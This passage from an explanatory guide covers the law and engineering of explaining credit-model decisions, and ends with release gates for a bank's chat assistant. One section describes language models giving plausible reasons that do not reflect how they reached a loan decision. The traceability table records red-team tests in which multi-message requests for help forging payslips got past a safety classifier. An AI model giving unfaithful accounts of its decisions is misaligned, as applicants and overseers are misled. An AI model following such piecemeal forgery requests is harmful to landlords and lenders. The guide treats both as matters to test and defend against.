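That would be a mistake, because the duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted. Both were already in force, and neither has an exception for complicated technology. The CFPB can withdraw its own commentary quickly, but it has to go through formal rule-making to change Regulation B, and only Congress can repeal ECOA. Applicants can also sue under ECOA themselves, whatever the bureau's priorities are.

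Since the withdrawal, lenders no longer have a plain statement of how the federal bureau reads the law, and applicants' lawyers can no longer cite it as current policy. A footnote in the circular also said that lenders using methods that estimate a complex model's reasons after the event had to be able to validate those estimates, which might be impossible for some models. A lender might now argue that a plausible estimate is good enough, but the official interpretation still requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which leaves little room for an estimate nobody has checked.

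The bank should cite the statute and the regulation in its requirements. If it had cited only the circular, an engineer could have looked it up in June 2025, found it withdrawn and deleted the requirement.

### New discrimination rules, same notices

A bigger change came in 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B. The final rule, published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removes the disparate impact test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it fell much harder on one protected group, even when nobody intended this. A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

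The rule did not change the notice provisions, so a declined applicant has the same right to reasons as before. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices and record-keeping among the parts left unchanged.

For the bank's loan model, the rule mainly affects the requirement on proxies for protected traits. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral factor as a proxy. The lender no longer violates Regulation B if the model learned the proxy without anyone intending it, which is how machine learning models usually acquire proxies.

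There are still good reasons to keep the requirement. Some states have their own laws against disparate impact in lending, and the federal Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages and home improvement loans. A fair housing group has also asked a federal court to strike down the new rule. A bank that drops its tests now may have to rebuild them, and it won't be able to recover data it didn't collect in the meantime. A bank that has tested its model, found a proxy and left it in would also have trouble claiming afterwards that nobody knew.

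Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the same problem in November 2026, warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. Lenders often promote these records as a way to reach people with little credit history. The warning doesn't change any rule, but it concerns the kind of data a bank would add to improve its model.

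Decline letters cannot make up for the lost test either. Congress hoped that having to explain their decisions would make lenders less inclined to discriminate, and a letter that gives "postcode" as a reason would certainly attract attention. But 500 applicants from one district might each receive a truthful letter about length of employment, and none of them could tell that people elsewhere with similar finances had been approved. Finding that out requires comparing the groups, and only the bank has the data to do it.

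### Colorado's wider duty

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more of lenders than federal law does. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a bank must clearly disclose its use of AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI contributes to the denial of a loan or a new account, the bank must show the customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct mistakes.

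Regulation B makes the lender select the few factors that mattered most, "the principal reasons". Colorado's law has a different standard, "all the data", so an applicant may find a wrong salary figure that lowered the score but wasn't among the main reasons. A raw printout of 300 model inputs, though, would satisfy almost nobody, because an applicant can't spot an error in "Variable 212: 0.37". The bank therefore needs a plain description of every input, which gives its engineers a practical reason to use fewer of them.

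Correcting an error doesn't help the applicant unless the bank also reconsiders the application. The bank could require that when an applicant proves an input wrong, the system scores the application again within five working days and a loan officer sends the applicant the result.

Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover automated decisions about existing accounts and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. The chat assistant could therefore come under the law if the bank lets it decide whether a borrower may change a repayment date, which a team would miss if it had applied the law only to the loan model.

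### What validators and supervisors can expect

The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, in a letter called SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that many banks had built their validation departments around, and is much less demanding in tone.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may find it relevant. It defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a loan model trained on repayment records. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a rule that rejects applicants under 18.

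The agencies say very little about explainability. In the part on conceptual soundness (whether a model's design makes sense), they accept that validators can't always evaluate a model's theory. They suggest that for some models it may be more practical to use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Because these are alternatives, a bank could compare a complex model with a simpler one, find that they mostly agree, and never examine why the complex model declined anyone.

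The guidance also defines model risk by its potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A false reason in a decline letter costs the bank little unless somebody sues, so a validator who worked only from SR 26-2 could reasonably rate it a low risk. The bank itself has to add the applicant's interests to the validators' instructions.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agents, though the agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips, the loan model calculates the score, and another language model writes the letter. Only the scoring step comes under the guidance, but a wrong income figure at the first step or an invented reason at the last would also make the letter false. ECOA applies to the whole decision, so the bank should test all three steps.

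The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault the bank merely for skipping interpretability measures, but can act if the bank's letters break Regulation B because nobody understood the model.

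The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance specific to credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow, but for now American banks have no detailed federal standard for what their validators should be able to explain.

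### The dispute over unexplained denials

In November 2026, the OCC followed this guidance with its framework for examining AI. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected that the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank can "claim its processes are credible" if it can't explain a denial. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision that involves AI and independent audits of lending models.

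The OCC holds that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework. The OCC acknowledges that an opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain, and it includes explainability among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a use of AI.

ECOA already entitles applicants to specific reasons for a credit denial, so a new guarantee would add little for them unless it required more detail. Regulation B requires those reasons to be accurate, but applicants can't see the model, so they can't tell whether theirs are. Private lawsuits won't uncover many false reasons that sound plausible. An examiner could find them by taking 100 declined applications and asking the bank to reproduce the reasons for each, but the framework leaves examiners to decide whether to run such a check. Independent audits are therefore the more useful half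 of Better Markets' proposal.

The bank can run the same exercise on 100 applications before release, with people who didn't build the letter software, and it doesn't have to wait for a regulator to settle the matter first.

### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR gives European applicants their main right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the GDPR gives refusal of credit as an example. A lender can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender relying on a contract or consent must let the applicant request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

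The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it much harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having their own staff sign the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had told a declined applicant their score and how scoring works in general, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

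The bank builds its own model, so it can't shift responsibility to an outside agency. The ruling suggests that judges will look at who actually makes the decision. If only two loan officers reviewed the 12,000 monthly declines, a court could easily conclude that the model made those decisions and the officers only recorded them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court explained what counts as "meaningful information". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

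This goes beyond Regulation B. An American letter can give only "length of employment" as the reason, while a European applicant might expect to learn that another eight months in the same job would have led to approval. The second explanation is far more useful but easier to get wrong. It holds only for the model that made the decision and only if nothing else about the applicant changes, but many readers will take it as a promise.

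Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. Under the same ruling, a company that wants to protect one must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. A bank that rents a scoring model needs a contract that obliges the supplier to cooperate.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, includes a similar right specifically for loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view and request a review by a person.

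The AI Act also classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 86, a person who receives a significant adverse decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants should be able to use this right by December 2027 at the latest, when the rules for high-risk credit systems start to apply.

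Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it will matter most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. If a loan officer genuinely considers each case, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply but Article 86 still does, so the bank gains little by arranging its human review to avoid the duty to explain.

The AI Act covers the other two audiences as well. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is both provider and user. The national financial supervisor will normally enforce these rules for banks.

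### Does "Basel" require explainable credit models?

Shah and Person's sample requirement was that a credit scoring model "must be explainable to comply with Basel model risk guidelines". Statements like this are common in industry advice, but the Basel texts don't support them as written.

The Basel Committee's standards mostly set how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and they have no legal force until a country adopts them. The rules closest to explainability apply to banks whose supervisors let them use their own models to calculate capital for credit risk. Such a bank must document how its rating system works, show that the model predicts well, and have people review the model's output. Its rating criteria must be clear enough for outsiders, such as auditors and supervisors, to understand and reproduce the ratings. The bank must document a purchased model even if it contains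 the vendor's trade secrets.

A very opaque model would have trouble meeting those rules, so the popular statement has some basis. But the rules require the bank to make the model understandable to the validator and the supervisor, not to the applicant. And they don't apply to the loan model if the bank calculates its capital by the standard method and uses the model only to approve or decline customers. Under the committee's broader principles, supervisors should check that a bank's board understands the limits of its risk models and that the bank validates them independently. The principles don't set a standard for explaining individual decisions.

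*Managing explanations* is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and its recommendations are its authors' own. It is sometimes mistaken for a Basel rule, partly because the Basel Committee is also based at the BIS. The paper finds that existing rules deal with explainability only at a high level, which would be odd if Basel already required it. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, with suitable safeguards, and it doesn't recommend banning models that are hard to explain. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of lending or set a minimum for the capital requirements they produce.

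The European Central Bank comes closer to the popular version of what the law demands. In its 2025 guide to banks' internal models, it expects models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. However, the guide sets out a supervisor's expectations for capital models, not legal requirements for credit decisions.

The bank should replace the reference to Basel with the duty it has in mind. For American applicants, the requirement might be: "Every decline letter gives the principal reasons that Regulation B requires, taken from the model version or loan officer that made the decision." A separate requirement can state what the validators need. Obtaining true reasons from a model is a technical problem, and any solution has to satisfy the duties below.

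| Duty | Audience | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Applicant | The specific principal reasons, accurate to the factors used | Binding, and applicants can sue |
| FCRA | Applicant | The credit score used, its key factors and the supplier of the report | Binding when the lender relied on a consumer report |
| Colorado's AI law | Customer | The use of AI, the data behind a denial and a way to correct it | Binding in Colorado from 1 January 2027 |
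| SR 26-2 | Validators and supervisor | Evidence that the design is sound, possibly including interpretability measures | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| OCC framework on AI | Supervisor | Whatever the examiner asks about purpose, risk and controls | No enforceable standards |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applicant | The procedure and principles actually applied, and access to a person who can intervene | Binding for solely automated decisions |
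| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Binding, by December 2027 at the latest |
| AI Act, rules for providers | Validators, loan officers and supervisor | Output that staff can interpret, and technical documentation | Binding from December 2027 |
| Basel rules on internal ratings | Validators and supervisor | Documentation, reproducible ratings and proof of predictive power | Binding only through national law, for models that set capital |

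## Building explanations into a credit model

To make sure that its decline letters give true reasons, the bank can replace "the model must be explainable" with four requirements, each with a measure and a pass mark (the figures are illustrations):

| Requirement | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons reflect what the model used | A second program, written by another team, recalculates the reasons for every declined application | The same reasons, or the letter waits for a loan officer |
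| | Testers take 300 applications that just pass, worsen one factor in each until it fails, and read the letter | All 300 letters name the worsened factor |
| The same case gets the same reasons | The system processes 1,000 past declines twice, on different days | Identical reasons in the same order for all 1,000 |
| An applicant understands the wording | 100 people who have applied for loans read a letter and explain what counted against the applicant | At least 90 get every reason right |
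| The letter goes out in time | Days from the completed application to the letter | Every letter leaves by day 25, five days before the legal deadline |

The recalculation catches programming mistakes, but if both teams use the same faulty method, their programs will produce the same wrong result. The test with worsened applications avoids this problem because the testers know the true reason in advance. If 300 of these tests succeed without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. Applications with one worsened factor are easier to explain than most real ones, where several things are wrong at once, so the testers should also worsen two or three factors together.

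Some applications never reach the model. If a fixed rule refuses every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, the refusal letter must name the bankruptcy, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B. The system therefore has to record which rule, model or person made each decision.

The bank doesn't legally have to explain in the letter how a factor counted against the applicant, but it can set itself a higher standard. "You are using 90% of your credit limits" takes no more space than "proportion of balances to limits", and the applicant can check it against an account statement.

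### A readable model or an explained one

Before training starts, the bank has to choose between a model that people can read and a complex one that needs a separate method to explain it.

The oldest readable model is the points table, or scorecard. Engineers sort each factor about an applicant into bands, such as credit use below 30%, and compare how common each band is among people who repaid and people who defaulted. A statistical method called logistic regression then gives each factor a weight, which determines its points. The weakness is that a band gets the same points whatever else is in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of a credit limit counts the same for someone with 15 years of clean history as for someone with two years and recent missed payments.

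An explainable boosting machine replaces the points with curves. It takes the factors in turn, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and repeats this for up to ten thousand rounds. This produces one curve per factor, which engineers can plot. The model adds up the values on the curves to get the score.

The machine can also learn terms for pairs of factors, but these are harder to interpret. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained such a machine on loans from the American platform Lending Club. One pair term suggested that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones. The term only adjusts the separate curves for income and loan size, which both looked sensible, so the total score may have been sensible too, but the term would be awkward to explain to an applicant. Adding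 nine pair terms improved performance by at most 0.4%, so a lender with similar data could leave them out.

Boosted trees are more flexible. The model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which can combine several factors and corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Engineers can impose monotonic constraints, which fix the direction of a factor's effect, so that another missed payment, for example, can never improve a score. Constrained trees fall between the two paths, because people know which way each factor moves the score but can't read the score off hundreds of trees. The bank therefore needs another method to calculate the reasons.

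The second path starts with unconstrained trees or a neural network, and most lenders who take it explain the model's scores with LIME or SHAP. LIME generates imaginary applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP divides the score among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models. If an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. At the bank, explanations that were right 90% of the time would put false reasons in 1,200 letters a month. An explanation can also predict a model's output well while relying on facts the model never used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American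 courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, although COMPAS may not have used race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to read, especially when the data has meaningful columns such as income and debt. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them.

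Rudin's critics can reply that complex models sometimes predict better, which also helps applicants because the bank can approve more people who will repay. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts with the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, where random guessing would get 0.5.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, cite a benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 0.03 to 0.05. Their own test used Taiwanese credit card data and included a hybrid, in which boosted trees correct the errors of a logistic regression. The table sets their results beside those from Lending Club:

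| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 (hybrid) |
| Lending Club loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674 (explainable boosting machine) |

On the Taiwanese data, the boosted trees ranked about 56 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly than the logistic regression did, a difference a lender would notice. On the Lending Club data, they ranked only 3 or 4 more correctly, and the readable model did best. Schwartz and colleagues then cut the inputs from 87 to 10 with little loss of accuracy. But they didn't try hard to optimise the original models, so the boosted trees might have done better with more work.

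Monotonic constraints reduce a model's predictive performance very little. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets with three software libraries. The constraints reduced the AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. The largest losses were on small datasets with many constrained factors, while the loss on large datasets was typically below 0.2%. The bank approves 28,000 loans a month and would have about a million in its records after three years, so it could expect a loss near the bottom of that range.

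The case for using a complex model is therefore fairly strong if the alternative is the plain scorecard, but weak if it is one of the newer readable models, at least until someone tests those on more data. The bank can settle the question for its own customers with a requirement such as: "The team trains a readable model first. It may use a complex model only if the AUC on later loans is at least 0.01 higher." Rudin similarly proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate a readable one would be.

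### How Shapley values divide a score

Rudin's other objection, that explanations are only approximations, applies well to LIME but less well to some uses of Shapley values. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the American bank Wells Fargo applied his method to declined loans in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The factors are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant whom the bank would approve.

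For a model with K factors, the contribution of factor k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

- S is a set of factors that doesn't include k, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values.
- The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

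The calculation starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one factor at a time. Factor k's contribution is the change in score when its value is swapped in, averaged over every possible order of swaps. The contributions always add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

Every number comes from running the bank's own model, rather than a second model built to imitate it. The calculation gives an exact answer to one question about the model, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that question.

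It also takes a lot of computing. Six factors require 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, and 20 factors require more than a million. Lenders therefore combine related inputs into a few groups or use faster approximations. Some approximations rely on random samples, so the same case can get different reasons on different days. The bank can prevent this by storing the sample and reusing it.

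For a linear model the formula becomes very simple. Swapping in a factor's value moves the score by the same amount whatever the order, so there is nothing to average:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

If the bank compares the applicant with a whole group, the reference value is the group's average.

### The choice of reference group

Even a simple linear model that estimates the log-odds of repayment can produce two different main reasons for the same refusal. If p is the probability that the applicant repays, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even chance and rises as repayment becomes more likely. The model's factors include credit use, which is the share of available credit that the applicant has drawn, and the number of months since a late payment.

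| | Credit use | Months since a late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2.0 | 0.02 |
| Applicant | 0.90 | 6 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.40 | 36 |
| Contribution against all applicants | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 0.70 | 30 |
| Contribution against applicants just above the pass mark | −0.40 | −0.48 |

Compared with all applicants, this person's main problem is credit use, which contributes −2.0 × (0.90 − 0.40) = −1.00. If we keep the same model but compare the same person with people who only just qualified, the main problem is the recent late payment, because those people had also used a lot of their credit.

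The official commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. A requirement to "give the principal reasons" must therefore specify the reference group to be complete. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with 20 factors, the choice of group can determine which ones the applicant hears about. With only two factors, the letter would probably list both, whichever group was used.

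*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for comparing the applicant with a reference profile close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the bank declined someone instead of approving them, and it should direct the applicant to where they fell short. But Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a profile with maximum or near-maximum values. Comparing applicants with that profile shows how they differ from an ideal borrower, who may have qualified by a wide margin.

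One practical advantage of the average of all applicants is that it stays the same when the bank changes its pass mark. That would be a poor reason to prefer it, though, because a new pass mark changes what the applicant had to achieve.

A lender that explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with people just above the pass mark still has to choose which people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this choice on simulated credit records, with 400 declined applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with 50 random people from a narrow band of scores just above the pass mark, then with the 50 people in that band most similar to the applicant. The main reason for refusal changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the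 model's errors.

In the most pronounced case, the applicant had one seriously overdue account and had drawn 53% of the available credit. The random group had also drawn 53% on average, so credit use didn't count against the applicant and the overdue account was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group also had a late payment, but the group had drawn only 27%, so credit use became the main reason. The data are simulated, but if the same rate held at the bank, the choice of comparison group would change the main reason in 3,840 letters a month.

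The bank's requirement must therefore be quite detailed: "The system compares each factor with its average among all applicants who scored within 0.3 log-odds above the pass mark in the previous calendar year. It uses the same group for every letter until the policymaker approves a new one." Engineers who accept a SHAP tool's default settings may instead compare applicants with the model's training data. A lender's training data usually covers past borrowers rather than either of the groups in the commentary.

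### What tests of explanation tools have found

The best-known early test of explainability tools in lending came from FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and researchers at Stanford, and Blattner and Spiess (2023) updated it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The team built a range of lending models, applied tools from seven companies and several open-source ones, and checked, among other things, whether different tools produced consistent results for the same questions about the same model. A bank can still copy this design when it chooses a supplier, but consistency is only a first check, because two tools that share a faulty assumption will produce matching results.

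More recently, Lin and Wang (2025) tested whether explanations stay consistent when a model is retrained. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, they trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts. The models differed only in their random seed and predicted almost equally well. Lin and Wang ranked 79 inputs by their SHAP values in each model, and agreement between the rankings was 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1.

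Much of that agreement came from the two ends of the list. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models, and some very rare events were always near the bottom. One input in the middle had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The third or fourth reason in a letter is more likely than the first to come from the middle of the list. But the study ranked inputs across all accounts rather than for individual applicants, so it can't show how many letters would have changed. The bank can find out by retraining its own model ten times and comparing the reasons for the same 1,000 declines.

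*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that LIME's explanations are less stable than SHAP's and take more computation. Nair and colleagues say that LIME's linear formula holds only near the applicant, so it can't explain the gap between that applicant and a very different one who was approved. LIME can still expose a fault in the model. If it shows that a higher income lowered someone's score, the model is probably wrong somewhere, but according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), that alone isn't enough to contest the individual decision.

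Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether an explanation is true to the model. One test keeps the factors the explanation names, replaces everything else and checks whether the result stays the same. Another replaces only the named factors and checks whether the result changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The two tests can give different results. A model might decline anyone with either large debts or a recent default, and an applicant might have both. A letter that names only the debts passes the first test, because the debts alone are enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the bank would decline the applicant even without the debts. The requirement has to specify the test, or a supplier can choose whichever one its product passes.

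Shapley values have a related weakness when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The formula splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter listing the top two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would remove the full 4. If the credit bureau had recorded credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Listing all four reasons solves the problem here, and so does using a model without interactions.

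A reason can also describe the model accurately and still make no sense to the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulated data so that a long credit history raised the risk for people who had used much of their available credit. One simulated applicant had more than 24 years of credit history, and its length counted against the application. A lender whose model had learned such a pattern would have to disclose it, however odd it looked. A monotonic constraint on length of history would have kept the model from learning it.

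The quality of explanations may also differ between groups. Kanziga and colleagues used survey data from four East African countries to measure how much of each result came from the readable part of their hybrid model. The share of people whose results depended heavily on the opaque part was 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in towns, and 32 points higher among people with no more than primary education than among the better educated. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan, and part of these gaps may be an artifact of the measure, which tends to be higher for people with a high predicted probability. The gaps are still a good reason for the bank to report its test results separately for each group.

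### Factors that move together

Many factors in credit data overlap. Credit use, for instance, is the balance divided by the limit. If an explanation tool replaces an applicant's credit use with the reference value but leaves the balance and limit unchanged, the model has to score a person who couldn't exist, and the score may be meaningless.

Overlap between inputs can also hide the main reason for a low score. Suppose two inputs record the same late payment and together lower the score by 1.0. Shapley values may attribute 0.5 to each, so credit use, which lowers the score by 0.6, ranks first even though the late payment lowered it more. Schwartz and colleagues warn that SHAP sometimes gives two closely related factors values with opposite signs.

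The usual remedy is to group related inputs before the calculation and replace them together, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with balance, limit and credit use. Adding up the separate contributions afterwards doesn't generally give the same result. But grouping makes the letter less specific, because "revolving credit" could mean a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to address them differently. The bank should therefore choose the groups and reason codes together before training, with someone from the team that writes the letters.

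Removing redundant inputs is simpler still. Schwartz and colleagues dropped the less important input from closely correlated pairs, but kept the ten most important inputs overall, and their models became very slightly more accurate.

### What would have changed the decision

Many applicants care more about what would get them a loan than about what lowered their score. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. The EU's highest court has suggested that lenders could give people similar information.

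In the linear example, suppose the applicant's total score is only 0.20 below the pass mark because other factors partly make up for the two bad ones. Either reducing credit use from 0.90 to 0.80 or waiting another ten months without a late payment would add 0.20, so the applicant could choose whichever is easier.

Rudin doubts that such explanations are good enough for important decisions. The "smallest" change depends on the person, and the lender doesn't know whether someone would find it easier to pay off $1,000 or to earn more. Nair and colleagues note that the line between approval and refusal is an estimate, and that every applicant gets a different point of comparison, which may be hard to justify to customers who compare letters. They suggest limiting the search to factors that people can change.

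A counterfactual, which tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval, doesn't replace the principal reasons for the refusal. Someone refused mainly because of three missed payments might have been approved if they had asked for $500 less, but a letter that mentioned only the loan amount would leave out the main reason. The bank can offer counterfactuals as well, under a separate requirement: "Before sending a suggested change, the system scores the changed application with the same model version and confirms that it passes. The letter gives the date until which the bank will honour the result if nothing else changes." Without that date, an applicant could spend a year paying down a credit card and then be refused under a new model.

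### When a language model gives the reasons

All these methods assume the score comes from a fixed set of facts. A lender could instead give a language model the whole application, ask it to approve or decline, and then ask why. Its explanation would probably be fluent and sensible, but it might have little to do with how the model reached the decision.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. When asked why a loan was declined, it is likely to mention low income and high debt because people often give those reasons. Nothing forces the explanation to match the calculation that produced the decision. If the model is asked to write out its reasoning before deciding, that reasoning may influence the decision, but the applicant's name or the order of the documents could still affect the decision without appearing in the text.

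Testers can catch some false explanations by changing a fact that the model didn't mention. If changing the applicant's name turns a refusal into an approval, the stated reasons were incomplete. But testers can't try every fact, so passing these tests doesn't prove that a model's stated reasons are true. A bank that owes applicants accurate reasons therefore shouldn't let a language model make the credit decision.

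A safer design has another program calculate the reasons and a language model then put them into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied social disparities in such explanations. Its template gives the language model the three factors with the largest SHAP values, the person's figures, and the figures for people who were successful.

A bank that copied the template would need to change two things. First, the three largest values can include a factor that *helped* the applicant, which should not be given as a reason for refusal. Second, the template includes protected traits that the scoring model never used. A study of disparities needs them, but in a bank's system they could only lead the language model to write differently to different groups.

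Fixed sentences for each reason code avoid both problems, and lawyers can approve them once. The chat assistant can use the same sentences. When a customer asks it why they were declined, ordinary code should retrieve the reasons stored with the decision and display them word for word, so that the chat matches the letter.

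## Release decisions and later changes

After testing the chat assistant and the loan model, the bank decides at a release gate whether each can go into use. A system can't pass the gate until every guardrail requirement has a test result, a named approver and a recorded decision.

If the result meets the requirement, the approver passes the system. If it doesn't, the approver can send the system back for a fix and a new test, restrict the release to the part that passed, or accept the residual risk in writing. In a restricted release, an assistant that passes in English and fails in Spanish could launch in English only.

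An assistant that passes by just meeting the 0.1% limit will still give about 5 harmful answers a month. The policymaker accepted that rate at the design stage, before anyone had seen a harmful answer from this assistant, and so should read the test failures before signing.

The bank needs a gate before any real use, including a pilot with its own staff, who may also be customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

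### One hazard from risk to decision

The traceability record for one of the assistant's hazards might look like this:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A landlord relies on a payslip that someone forged with the assistant's help |
| Hazard | An answer contains usable help with a disallowed request |
| Requirement | A miss rate of at most 0.1%, shown with 95% confidence, because the bank tolerates 5 harmful answers a month among 5,000 disallowed requests |
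| Control | A classifier checks each draft answer, and the assistant has no tool for producing formatted documents |
| Test | 4,750 hidden requests to the complete assistant, with at most one failure allowed |
| First result | Three failures, all on requests spread over several messages |
| First decision | Fix: the classifier will check the whole conversation instead of the last message |
| Second result | One failure in 4,750 new requests |
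| Second decision | Pass, approved by the head of customer policy |
| Residual risk | About 5 harmful answers a month at the limit, and more if fraudsters find new wording |

Each result also needs the version numbers of the language model, the classifier and the test set, so that readers can tell which system passed.

An auditor can look up the forged payslip in the record and find out what the bank did about it. A year later, an engineer who wants to speed up the classifier by checking only the last message can look up the control and see that this change would undo a fix.

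A control can affect several requirements, so the record should link it to all of them. For example, if the fix raised the false refusal rate from 0.3% to 0.5%, the assistant would refuse 1,990 more permitted conversations a month. The approver wouldn't know about these refusals if the testers had repeated only the test that failed.

### Gaps in traceability

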